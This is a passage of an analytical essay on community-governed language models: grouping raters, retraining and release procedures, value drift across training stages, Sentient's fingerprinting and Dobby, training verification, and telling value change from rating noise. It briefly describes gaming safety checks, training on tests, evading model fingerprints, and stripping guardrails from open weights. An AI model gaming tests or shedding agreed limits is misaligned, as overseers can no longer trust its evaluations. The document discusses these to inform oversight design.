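The sum pulls the participant towards the people they are currently linked to, $N_i$. The last term pulls them back towards their original view, most strongly on the values they care about most. Two people stay linked only while the distance between their positions is within both of their tolerances. Over the rounds, α shrinks and the members of each linked group settle on a shared position. No central office has to calculate the result, although in the experiments every participant could discover every other participant.

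Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 people who took part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân and to survey results from 36 European countries. They set the same tolerance for everyone, based on the distances between participants' views.

| Tolerance | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of distances | 45 | 11 |
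| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quarter of distances | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not run |

Among the eight Dutch groups, one ranked becoming the country's supplier of sustainable energy first and another ranked it last. With the countries in two groups, the split was mainly between western Europe and a more religious group made up largely of eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal.

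Participants were closer to their group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone, but grouping like-minded people almost guarantees that result. With the smallest tolerance, the Dutch participants formed one large group and 44 much smaller ones, many with only one person. The study used existing survey data and trained no AI model. It therefore supports the method as a way of finding groups, but does not show whether people would be happier with a chatbot built for their group.

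### Would separate models deepen divisions?

If each community has its own model, its members may hear less from people who disagree with them. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reply that their groups are not permanent, because participants can form new links and drop old ones. But in their experiments, links changed only while the program was calculating an agreement from fixed survey answers. No participants used a group's model for a year and then reported their values again. If a model influences its users, they might move towards their group's position and become less tolerant of other groups, which would make new links rarer.

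Halpern and colleagues keep the number of reward models small, partly to avoid a separate echo chamber for every user. An operator could also leave out the most extreme models. Showing people several answers side by side would expose them to other views. Letting each person choose one model is more convenient but loses this benefit. The researchers' experiments measured how well the reward models matched raters' choices and how much the models differed from one another, so the effect on users remains untested.

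Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. A community can choose how blunt its chatbot should be, but if one group's model helps people make a dangerous drug, a stricter model does not protect the other groups. Halpern and colleagues accept that a common standard may suit safety, and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often better on highly sensitive issues. Somebody still has to decide which questions the common standard covers, and the people who want separate models may disagree about that too.

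## Retraining the model and deciding on its release

Whichever rule combines the ratings, the result does not change a model until someone trains the model on it. The person or company that does the training also makes several choices that no rater voted on.

### One update, step by step

For example, a community's current model might refuse to answer the teenager's question about drugs, although the community now prefers a frank reply with safety warnings. A full update would have six steps.

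| Step | Who would do it | How one party could overrule the community |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the accepted ratings and publish their hash | The operator or a smart contract | Choose which replies people get to rate, or close the round at a convenient moment |
| Train a candidate from the current model | Whoever owns the computers | Add other data, or change a setting such as β |
| Test the candidate against fixed safety checks | The developer or outside testers | Write checks that an unwelcome candidate will fail |
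| Approve or reject it | Raters, token holders or a board | Ignore the vote, or buy enough tokens to win it |
| Release it | Whoever runs the servers | Keep the old model running, or give the new one standing instructions that users can't see |
| Keep the old version and return to it if necessary | Whoever runs the servers | Undo a change that the community wanted |

Freezing the ratings lets everyone know which judgements the candidate should reflect. The safety checks have to stay out of the training data, because a model trained on a test can pass it without becoming safer. The checks also have to stay the same while a candidate is being tested. But a check that requires the model to refuse every question about drugs would block the change people asked for. The community therefore needs a way to revise the checks, preferably before training starts, so that nobody can adjust them to suit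 a particular candidate.

Voters can judge the new model by comparing its answers with the old model's on a published set of questions, including some that the organisers didn't choose. How often to run the cycle depends on how quickly the operator can tell a real change of opinion from noise.

Even an open vote may leave the decision to a few large token holders, which critics quoted by Fortune (2026) call "decentralization theater".

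### Which stage of training sets a model's views

Even if everyone follows the procedure, the new ratings may hardly change the model. After a model's initial training on a large body of text, developers usually train it further in two stages. It first learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then learns from comparisons between answers, which is called preference training. Most community feedback would be used in preference training.

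*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how each training stage affects a model's views. The researchers used two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models with three to eight billion parameters. At many points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

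Fine-tuning changed the models' views quickly. When the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak in the first 9% of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. These shifts matched the training data, where 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mostly choose these data sets to teach a model to follow instructions, so they may set its views without meaning to.

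Preference training on two popular public data sets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which seems a little strong. In their figures for three topics, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 1 to 27 points, depending on the topic and training method.

They suspected that the data caused the weak effect, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style or length rather than in the view they expressed. To test this, they generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. With direct preference optimisation, the smallest Llama model became 53 points more supportive of immigration when supportive answers were preferred. When answers opposing immigration were preferred, it moved only part of the way. With PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, its support changed by no more than two points in either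 case.

This means that raters in a feedback scheme need to see pairs of replies that differ on the disputed question. If both replies to the teenager are refusals, one curt and one polite, the developer won't learn from even a million comparisons that people want a frank answer. It also means that whoever picks the fine-tuning examples may have more influence than all the raters, so the community could write or approve those examples itself. The experiments measured fairly small models' answers to direct questions, so the balance between the stages may differ in larger models.

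### How tightly to hold the model to its earlier self

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for moving away from the old model. When they weakened this penalty by lowering β, the model's views moved further. A strong penalty preserves abilities and safety habits that the new ratings don't cover, but it preserves outdated views equally well.

In repeated updates, the developer also has to decide which old model to measure from. If each update measures from the version just before it, the best solution to the training formula after *n* updates is

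$$\frac{P_n(A)}{P_n(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}\; e^{\,n(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the original model's probability for each answer. Consider a model that began with A and B equally likely, raters who prefer A 66% of the time, and β = 1. The first update makes the model choose A 66% of the time, as the raters do. A second update on the same opinions raises this to 79%, and a fifth to 96%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the model has become far more one-sided than the public. If opinion then reverses, the model needs five more updates to get back to an even split.

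Measuring every update from the original model avoids this. The model stays at 66% however often the developer repeats the update, and it follows a reversal in raters' preferences at once. But answers the original model almost never gave remain rare. If it gave the frank reply 1% of the time and 66% of raters now prefer that reply, an update at β = 1 raises its share only to about 2%. At β = 0.1 the share would be 88%, but the weaker penalty would also let the rest of the model's behaviour move further from the original. Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect more than its size.

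### When a model learns every night

Most studies of learning from feedback cover one or a few rounds. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small models (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) through nightly updates for up to a year, in 127 runs. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, a judge selected the attempts worth learning from, and the model trained on them overnight. Training updated only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original model stayed frozen.

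In most runs, the task was to buy a requested product in a simulated online shop. The score was the average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 fixed tasks that never appeared in training. The smaller model started at about 13.

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself | 27 | Not run |
| The model, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year |
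| A separate model that read the user's reaction | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | Not run |

For a week, the models that judged their own work improved almost as fast as the first group, reaching an average of 55, but then they lost most of the gain. Four adapter designs, including some meant to preserve earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline.

The separate reader of reactions worked better, but an earlier version of it scored polite replies as approval. When a simulated shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" after a failed purchase, it scored the attempt as a full success. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night. The later version, which appears in the table, first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between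 9 and 22 by day 60. Failures made up at most 10% of their lessons over that time. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 in runs scored on the true outcome, but Kongsilp could not establish whether this caused the decline.

Across 97 of the 14-day runs, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence because all the models started at a similar level. In seven of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or less.

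### Forgetting

Training on correct examples can also damage a model's existing abilities. A network stores its abilities in shared weights, so training on one subject changes weights that other abilities depend on, and nothing in the new examples corrects the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they usually counter it by mixing old examples into each update or by penalising changes to weights that were important for earlier abilities.

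Kongsilp saw what looks like forgetting in simulated customer service. The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned only from conversations that had truly succeeded, and 72% of them concerned airlines. After 30 days, its success rate on airline tasks had risen from 28% to 35%, but its rate on telecom tasks, which it never practised, had fallen from 32% to 10%. Its rate on retail tasks also fell, from 11% to 6%, but that change is within the noise. The nightly training included lessons from the recent past, but these were just as skewed towards airlines.

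A community's feedback is also likely to be lopsided, because people rate what interests them. The checks before release therefore need to include subjects that few people rated. In Kongsilp's study, only the telecom exam could reveal the largest loss.

The customers in that simulation couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, and often thanked it when it had failed. When the model learned from their reactions, 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures, and its overall success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Chatbot raters are in a similar position when they can judge the tone of an answer about drugs but not whether the dose is right.

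The study used very small models and simulated users, and it measured task success, not values. In the shop, "collapse" mostly meant that the model stopped completing purchases. The study is good evidence that small errors in selecting feedback can build up over many updates, but much weaker evidence about how fast they would build up in a large assistant.

### Learning from ordinary conversations

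Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got better results from real conversations, though with far fewer rounds of training. Their method needs neither ratings nor a reward model. If a user asks for a yes or no, receives a sentence and complains, the method shows the complaint to the same model and calculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been in hindsight. Each word $y_i$ gets the signal

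$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y_i \mid \text{conversation, user's next message, earlier words})}{P(y_i \mid \text{conversation, earlier words})}$$

Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. Here, the unwanted words after "yes" would become less likely.

The researchers trained four models with four to eight billion parameters on 14,000 conversations from WildChat. All four improved by 1 to 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a model's answers beat a reference model's. Scores for following instructions and for general knowledge rose slightly or barely changed. The only clear loss was the smallest model's drop from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard prompts.

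These conversations had already taken place with other chatbots, so the trained models' own mistakes could not affect later data as they did in Kongsilp's runs. The tests also measured general usefulness rather than agreement with a community. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains a model towards what the user in the conversation wants. Without validators or a rule for combining views, a shared model trained this way would presumably favour the wishes of the people who talk to it most, including any who push it towards a bad answer.

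### Sentient's argument for loyal AI

Sentient has gone further than most in connecting a community to an actual language model. In *Training AI to be Loyal*, Oh and colleagues argue that a few companies now decide which opinions a model represents, and that its users should decide instead. They call a model loyal if its community owns it, sets its values and controls specific functions built into it.

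They want anyone to be able to obtain the model's weights, which makes ownership difficult to enforce. Their solution is the fingerprint, a secret question for which the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer. It would work as follows:

1. A company that wants to run the model signs an agreement, deposits a stake and receives a copy with its own fingerprints.
2. For every question from a user, the company asks Sentient's platform for a signed permission, so that the community can charge for use.
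3. Checkers pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions.
4. If the special answer comes back and the company has no permission on file for that question, it loses its stake.

Each fingerprint works only once because a check reveals it, so Oh and colleagues developed a way to put tens of thousands into one model. They report that about 4,000 survived further fine-tuning. They also propose using fingerprints to protect a model's values. If a company retrained a free-speech model to refuse political questions, checkers could identify the model, show that its values had changed and trigger the penalty.

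The fingerprints are easier to defeat than Sentient suggested in February 2025, when it called the mechanism "tamper-resistant". In October 2026, Sentient (2026) announced that its researchers had tested ten fingerprinting methods, including its own, and that a skilled attacker could evade nearly all of them without making the model much less useful. The company has since set up a public benchmark for better methods.

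### What Dobby's owners could decide

In early 2025 the Sentient Foundation released two small demonstration models called Dobby and told users it was building the rest of the family "with your feedback". Oh and colleagues describe the first model as loyal to personal freedom and cryptocurrency. Its training data included libertarian and cryptocurrency material and came partly from a small campaign that asked for contributions.

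The ownership campaign followed in February. By the company's count, 650,000 people took part. Each had to pass a randomised IQ test to prove "humanity and intelligence", and received a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique entry on a blockchain. According to Sentient (2025), holders could "later claim" ownership of the model and its fingerprints. The announcement does not mention a vote on what the model should value or whether to release it.

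The model card for Sentient's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, a larger version from the same month, describes community ownership as both current and planned. The company calls it the first model that is "community-owned, community-built, community-aligned, and community-controlled", but also writes that the community "will own Dobby" and govern it through feedback, voting and data. Sentient says it released this version in response to feedback on the smaller ones, but does not describe the feedback or what changed because of it. It also says the model kept Llama's general performance, although its own results show a fall from 93% to 85% on a test of following instructions.

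In June 2025 the company released Dobby Plus and said more than two million users had shaped it. CryptoSlate's *Sentient’s AI chatbot Dobby Plus challenges OpenAI with open-source, user-governed AI model* reported this from a company statement. At that point, voting rights and a share of profits were still only planned.

Sentient later introduced a tradable token, SENT, that does carry votes. According to CoinDesk, people who stake SENT can vote on matters including the project's treasury and the issue of new tokens. They get votes in proportion to their tokens, so the 650,000 participants do not have an equal say.

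There seems to be no public record of a vote that changed Dobby's training data, values or release. Some feedback may well have influenced the developers, but the only available evidence is Sentient's own statements. According to these, people could contribute data and comments, and Sentient decided what to do with them.

Sentient has since turned to other work. As of March 2026, the newest model in its *Dobby-Unhinged* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face dated from June 2025. In June 2026 the Sentient Foundation started a $42 million programme of grants and investments for open-source developers, according to Turner's (2026) *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*. In November the Sentient Foundation (2026) gave its product priorities as self-improving AI and ways of tracing where a model came from, and did not include Dobby in its list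 of projects.

### Checking that the approved data made the model

A fingerprint can at best show which model somebody is running, not that the developer trained it on the ratings the community approved. Outsiders have four main ways to check the training, none of which is complete.

Publishing hashes is the least resource-intensive way to document the retraining. The developer publishes a hash each for the frozen ratings, the training program and the finished weights. But the hashes don't connect the files to one another, so they can't be used to verify which ratings were used to train the model.

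An auditor could make that connection by repeating the training with the same starting model, data, program and random choices, and checking whether the same weights come out. This is feasible for small updates, such as one night of Kongsilp's shop training, which took between one and four minutes on a single graphics chip. For a large model, a full repeat could cost as much as the original training, and the auditor would need access to starting weights that most companies keep secret.

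Repeating the training honestly can also give different results. Computers round their calculations, and graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which creates tiny differences that grow. Developers can force a fixed order, but this makes training somewhat slower. Otherwise, the auditor has to accept weights that only approximately match, which gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes.

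The auditor can save money by repeating only random stretches of the training, starting from saved intermediate versions of the model. If the developer cheated in a tenth of the stretches, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of those. If the developer cheated in one stretch in a thousand, the chance is only 2%.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let anyone confirm that a particular program produced weights with a given hash from data with a given hash. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself, so it is not feasible for the largest models.

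Trusted hardware is more practical at scale. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of its inputs and outputs. Outsiders then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that nobody with physical access has broken the protection. This is awkward for a scheme meant to avoid dependence on one company.

None of the four methods covers what happens after the weights are finished. If the model runs only on a company's servers, users also need evidence that the company is running the approved version. Even then, a standing instruction such as "refuse all questions about drugs" could reverse the update's effect without changing the weights.

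### Going back, or going separate ways

An operator who keeps the old weights can restore them within minutes if a new version turns out to be harmful. The operator can just remove an adapter like Kongsilp's, since the original model never changed. A community vote could take days, so somebody probably needs the power to act alone. A rule could limit that power to restoring a version the community had already approved, and require a vote soon afterwards. The person with this power could still delay a change they disliked, but couldn't introduce one of their own.

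Reversal works only for copies that the operator controls. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

When a model's weights are open, people who lose a vote can train their own version, a remedy that no voting rule provides. Dobby is itself a modified Llama, and Hugging Face users have combined the larger Dobby with other models in 44 further versions. A dissenting group still needs data, skill and computers, and it usually has to accept the original developer's licence. Sentient's plan would make dissent harder, because a company that retrained the community's model towards other values would lose its stake. Saboteurs and groups that sincerely disagreed would face the same penalty.

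The same freedom lets anyone remove limits that the community agreed on. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to make a model's values resist deliberate fine-tuning have had little success. In a mild example, Sentient's model card for Dobby reports that the model lost some of Llama's guardrails, including those on profanity and financial advice. The company says Dobby still resists dangerous and criminal requests, but anyone who downloads it can try to remove those limits too.

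## Telling a change in values from noise

Suppose a developer retrains a model on every round of a community's ratings. The model will keep up with the community's values only if changes in the ratings reflect changes in those values. But ratings also change because people get tired, misread a question or never had a firm opinion.

### The tracking argument

The case for retraining often on public feedback has four premises:

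1. People's values change.
2. Their feedback expresses those values.
3. Broad participation captures the values of the whole community.
4. Frequent updating keeps the model close to them.

If all four hold, a model that learns continually from open feedback should stay closer to public values than one that a company trains once, though this doesn't settle whether it ought to stay close to them.

Clifton and colleagues made an early version of this case, arguing that open participation might bring more representative feedback. They argue that a permanent record of each retraining would also make a model easier to audit. They expect systems with access to people's data and transactions to infer "complex and dynamic human preferences" more accurately. To show why informal influence is not enough, they cite a 2018 petition by 4,000 Google employees against military work. Management gave up one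 contract, but could reverse that decision at any time because the employees had no vote. Clifton and colleagues concede that voters are often poorly informed, and that a larger electorate gives misinformation campaigns more opportunities.

More recently, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also argues that even broad agreement reached today would go out of date, because attitudes, laws and AI capabilities keep changing. Developers may therefore need to ask affected people for their preferences periodically and update the model's behaviour to match. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a risk of not updating. In their mathematical model of a society where everyone has an AI assistant, assistants that keep relying heavily on outdated assumptions about their users can stop people from adapting when conditions change.

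Human values clearly change over centuries, as the abolition of slavery shows. Retraining an AI every month requires knowing how much they change in a month, but there is much better evidence about how often people contradict themselves than about that.

### The same six kidney cases

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 such choices. Six of them appeared in every session, twice each time, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

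Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions with valid answers, and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and the study lasted up to two weeks.

When a case was repeated, participants differed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly divided. People who considered more facts, or who took longer to decide, were also less consistent.

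Keswani and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. The models from two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers split participants at the median on both measures of stability.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models across sessions | Participants | How their choices developed |
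|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by using more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts and kept changing their weights |

AI models were less accurate at predicting the choices of people in the last group. Small networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, the small networks also became less accurate for the last group as the number of questions since training increased.

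Little of this inconsistency looks like moral change. Even participants who finished all five sessions took only a little over eight days on average, and the study gave them no new arguments or information about how to allocate kidneys. The inconsistency was greatest on finely balanced cases, where a small lapse of attention can change the choice. Some repetitions fell within a single session of about 22 minutes, and few people revise their ethics that quickly. The published measure of consistency combines switches within a session with switches between sessions, so it doesn't show how much inconsistency the passing days added.

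Still, some of the change may have been genuine. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but often can't tell them apart from a record of choices.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

The second premise, that feedback expresses values, fails whenever people answer without a view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no settled opinion and answered to be cooperative.

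Other people form a preference on the spot, and it depends on how the question is worded. They choose differently when told a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate". Raters may also have steady views but be judging different things. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, their disagreement doesn't show that they want different chatbots.

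Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two public data sets of ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been purely random, removing those raters should have changed the averages much less. But removing inconsistent raters, like using TRUST's consistency score, also penalises people who are changing their minds.

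Choices between chatbot answers can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people compared pairs of answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of the comparisons where their first preference was only slight.

It is tempting to think that such errors cancel out in a large crowd, but they don't. If a share *p* of people really prefer answer A, and everyone gives the wrong answer at random with probability *e*, the share who choose A is

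$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

With *p* at 66% and *e* at 20%, the operator sees a share of 59.6%, however many people take part. If raters become more careless and *e* rises from 10% to 20% in a month, the observed share falls from 62.8% to 59.6%, which would look like a small change of opinion even though nobody has changed their mind.

An operator can correct for mistaken answers by asking people the same question twice. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, two answers from the same person differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is 32% when *e* is 20%. This was also the rate of disagreement in the ten-person study. An operator who sees 32% can work out *e*, and then the true figure of 66%. This assumes that everyone makes mistakes equally often and in both directions, which the results of Ghafouri and colleagues give reason to doubt.

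An operator can also detect a real change by asking the same people the same question again. Random mistakes produce about as many switches from A to B as from B to A, even when most people favour one side. Suppose 1,000 people answer the question about the teenager and drugs, then answer it again six months later. If 120 switch from "refuse" to "answer frankly" and 115 switch the other way, the operator has probably measured noise. If 160 switch one way and 75 the other, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The operator would still have to rule out other causes that shift answers in one direction, such as a new wording of the question.

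### When everyone becomes harder to please

The best evidence of such a common push comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

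"Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of all votes. For the same pair of models, their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or 1.53 points for English prompts. The share rose between 2023 and 2024 for all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in each year, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues conclude that users expected more as better models appeared, so an unchanged model seemed to get worse. They tested several rival explanations by re-estimating the trend with part of the data or with stricter controls.

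| Rival explanation | How the researchers tested it | Monthly rise that remained |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Used only easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 points |
| Companies ran the "unchanged" models differently | Used only models whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 points |
| The website changed | Measured the trend only within periods between edits to the voting page | 1.03 points |
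| Different people were voting | Compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |

People who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. But voters were no more likely to do so just after seeing a strong model, so the change seems to come from longer experience.

These tests make a change in the voters the most likely explanation, but they don't rule out others. The data contain no prompt text, so people may have asked for harder things in ways the controls missed. Each "voter" is a network address, which several people can share. The votes also can't show whether people demanded more or only noticed more faults. And because the models on the site improved almost steadily over those 16 months, anything else that grew during that time could have contributed.

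The change affected only one kind of judgement. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, those who chose an answer picked the stronger model's as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. The rising standard would have had little effect on a reward model trained on such choices, because a reward model learns only the gap between two scores. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have shown the change, but a developer could easily have mistaken it for a decline in the quality of the model being rated.

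A feedback scheme may therefore need a "both are bad" button. If a community comes to dislike every available reply to the teenager, choices between those replies will not reveal the change, however many are collected. The operator could also keep some pairs of replies fixed for comparison. When Chen and colleagues measured the monthly trend on other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for 18 models fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

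That correction removes whatever all the raters have in common, including any genuine change in what they want. For a scheme meant to follow values, that shared change may be the most valuable part of the data. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results against both a fixed standard and the current one. Their study is about expectations of quality, and doesn't show whether moral standards also moved.

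### What users send feedback about

Even sincere ratings might seldom concern values. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Three quarters had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, but only 152 had written a comment. Those 152 mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on a particular use, report a fault or suggest a feature. Apart from miscellaneous answers, raising a social or ethical concern was the least common main motive.

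Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the interface more than the users. It collected quick individual reactions to single answers and gave people no way to discuss them, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harm. Users also couldn't change or withdraw their feedback later. People who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments.

The survey is three years old, and its respondents were mostly young and male, recruited largely through social media and a platform for paid studies, so it can't show how common ethical feedback is among ChatGPT's users today. Still, it suggests that collecting more clicks won't necessarily reveal more about values. A scheme would need to include direct questions about values, and a lack of ethical complaints would be poor evidence that users had no ethical concerns.

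The third premise also requires the mix of participants to stay the same, or the operator to correct for changes in it. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another prefer the frank reply. If the first group supplies 70% of the raters, overall support is 51%. If it later supplies only half, support falls to 45% and the frank reply loses its majority, although no one has changed their mind. The operator can correct for this by reweighting the groups, but only if it records which group each rater belongs to. Payment can distort the results further, since some payment formulas penalise the people whose views change first.

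### How quickly to believe a change

The fourth premise is that frequent updating keeps the model close. This depends on how strongly the developer reacts to each new round. A common method is a running average:

$$v_t = (1-a)\,v_{t-1} + a\,y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the result of round *t*, such as the share of raters who prefer the frank reply, and $v_t$ is the estimate the developer trains on. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest round. Tomašev and colleagues use the same formula to describe how an assistant updates its picture of a user, and note that the picture can become outdated if *a* is low.

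If each round contains independent noise with variance σ², the variance *V* of the running average settles where $V = (1-a)^2 V + a^2\sigma^2$, which gives

$$V = \frac{a}{2-a}\,\sigma^2$$

A share $(1-a)^n$ of the gap remains *n* rounds after a sudden change of opinion. A small *a* suppresses noise but also slows the response to such a change.

| | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance, compared with a single round | 5% | 33% |
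| Rounds needed to close 90% of a sudden change | 22 | 4 |
| Lag behind opinion that moves one point per round | 9 points | 1 point |

With monthly rounds, the cautious setting (*a* = 0.1) would need almost two years to catch up with a sudden change, and the fast one (*a* = 0.5) would need four months. If 400 people rate in each round and opinion is evenly split, the typical sampling error of one round is 2.5 points. The running average reduces this error to 0.6 points at the cautious setting and 1.4 points at the fast one. Making the fast setting as steady as the cautious one would take about six times as many raters in each round.

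Running rounds more often doesn't avoid this trade-off if the total number of ratings stays the same, because each round then has fewer raters and more noise. Averaging reduces only noise that varies from round to round. If tiredness, a leading question or an unrepresentative crowd biases every round in the same direction, the average will be biased too.

An operator could normally use a small *a* and increase it when there is good evidence of a sudden change. With 400 raters and evenly split opinion, chance alone produces a result of 55% or more in 2 to 3% of rounds, but it produces three such rounds in a row less than once in 50,000 tries. After three such rounds, the operator could ask earlier raters the same question again to check whether people have changed their minds or only the mix of raters has changed.

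Developers may also need to update a model at different speeds for different subjects. A developer could follow changing fashions in tone quickly and changing views about dangerous requests slowly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes this as a continual decision about which values to preserve, update or apply only in some contexts. Statistics can show which mistakes each speed leads to, but somebody still has to decide whether it is worse to react to noise or to respond late to a real change.

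### What gives raters a say

A developer who has measured a real change still needs a reason to follow it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), that reason depends on the raters' role. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the public, even if nobody can show it is correct.

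The first three columns of this table summarise Coyne's argument, and the last applies it to ratings that change over time.

| Role of the raters | Who should rate | How to check the ratings | What a change in the ratings means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers | Possibly that raters have strayed from their instructions |
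| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement between raters | New information, or a shared mistake |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Don't penalise disagreement | Probably a change in the community's views |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't penalise disagreement | A new decision that the developer has reason to carry out |

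OpenAI's researchers were fairly open about the first role in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne doesn't object to such a filter in itself, but argues that a developer who uses one can't also claim that the raters have independent authority.

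A similar conflict arises in decentralised designs that promise to let a community decide but pay or rank its members for agreement. Coyne also warns that a company might advertise that the public has authority while keeping most of the control itself, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is.

Coyne thinks raters have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and that the developer probably also has to consent to being bound by them. On this account, open participation doesn't create authority, because volunteers with tokens meet neither condition, however many there are.

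Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question, and the teenager's request raises several kinds. Whether a stated dose is dangerous is a question of fact, so the operator should ask people who know. Whether a word is offensive depends on the community's standards. The designers may reasonably choose between a cheerful and a neutral tone themselves. Whether a chatbot should discuss drugs with teenagers at all is arguably a matter for a representative public. If these processes give conflicting instructions, someone has to decide how much each one counts, and Coyne leaves open who.

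### When the majority is wrong

Tracking can also teach a model to treat popularity as a sign of being right, if raters reward it for saying what most of them believe. A model trained this way in a slave-owning society would have learned to defend slavery and to argue against early abolitionists.

Asking more people doesn't remove this danger. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

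One partial remedy is to train a model to describe disagreement instead of repeating the majority view. It could report that most people in a community hold a view, give the best case against it, and help a dissenting user reason from their own premises. Raters would judge whether the description was fair. This works better for discussion than for action, because either helping with a request or refusing it favours one side.

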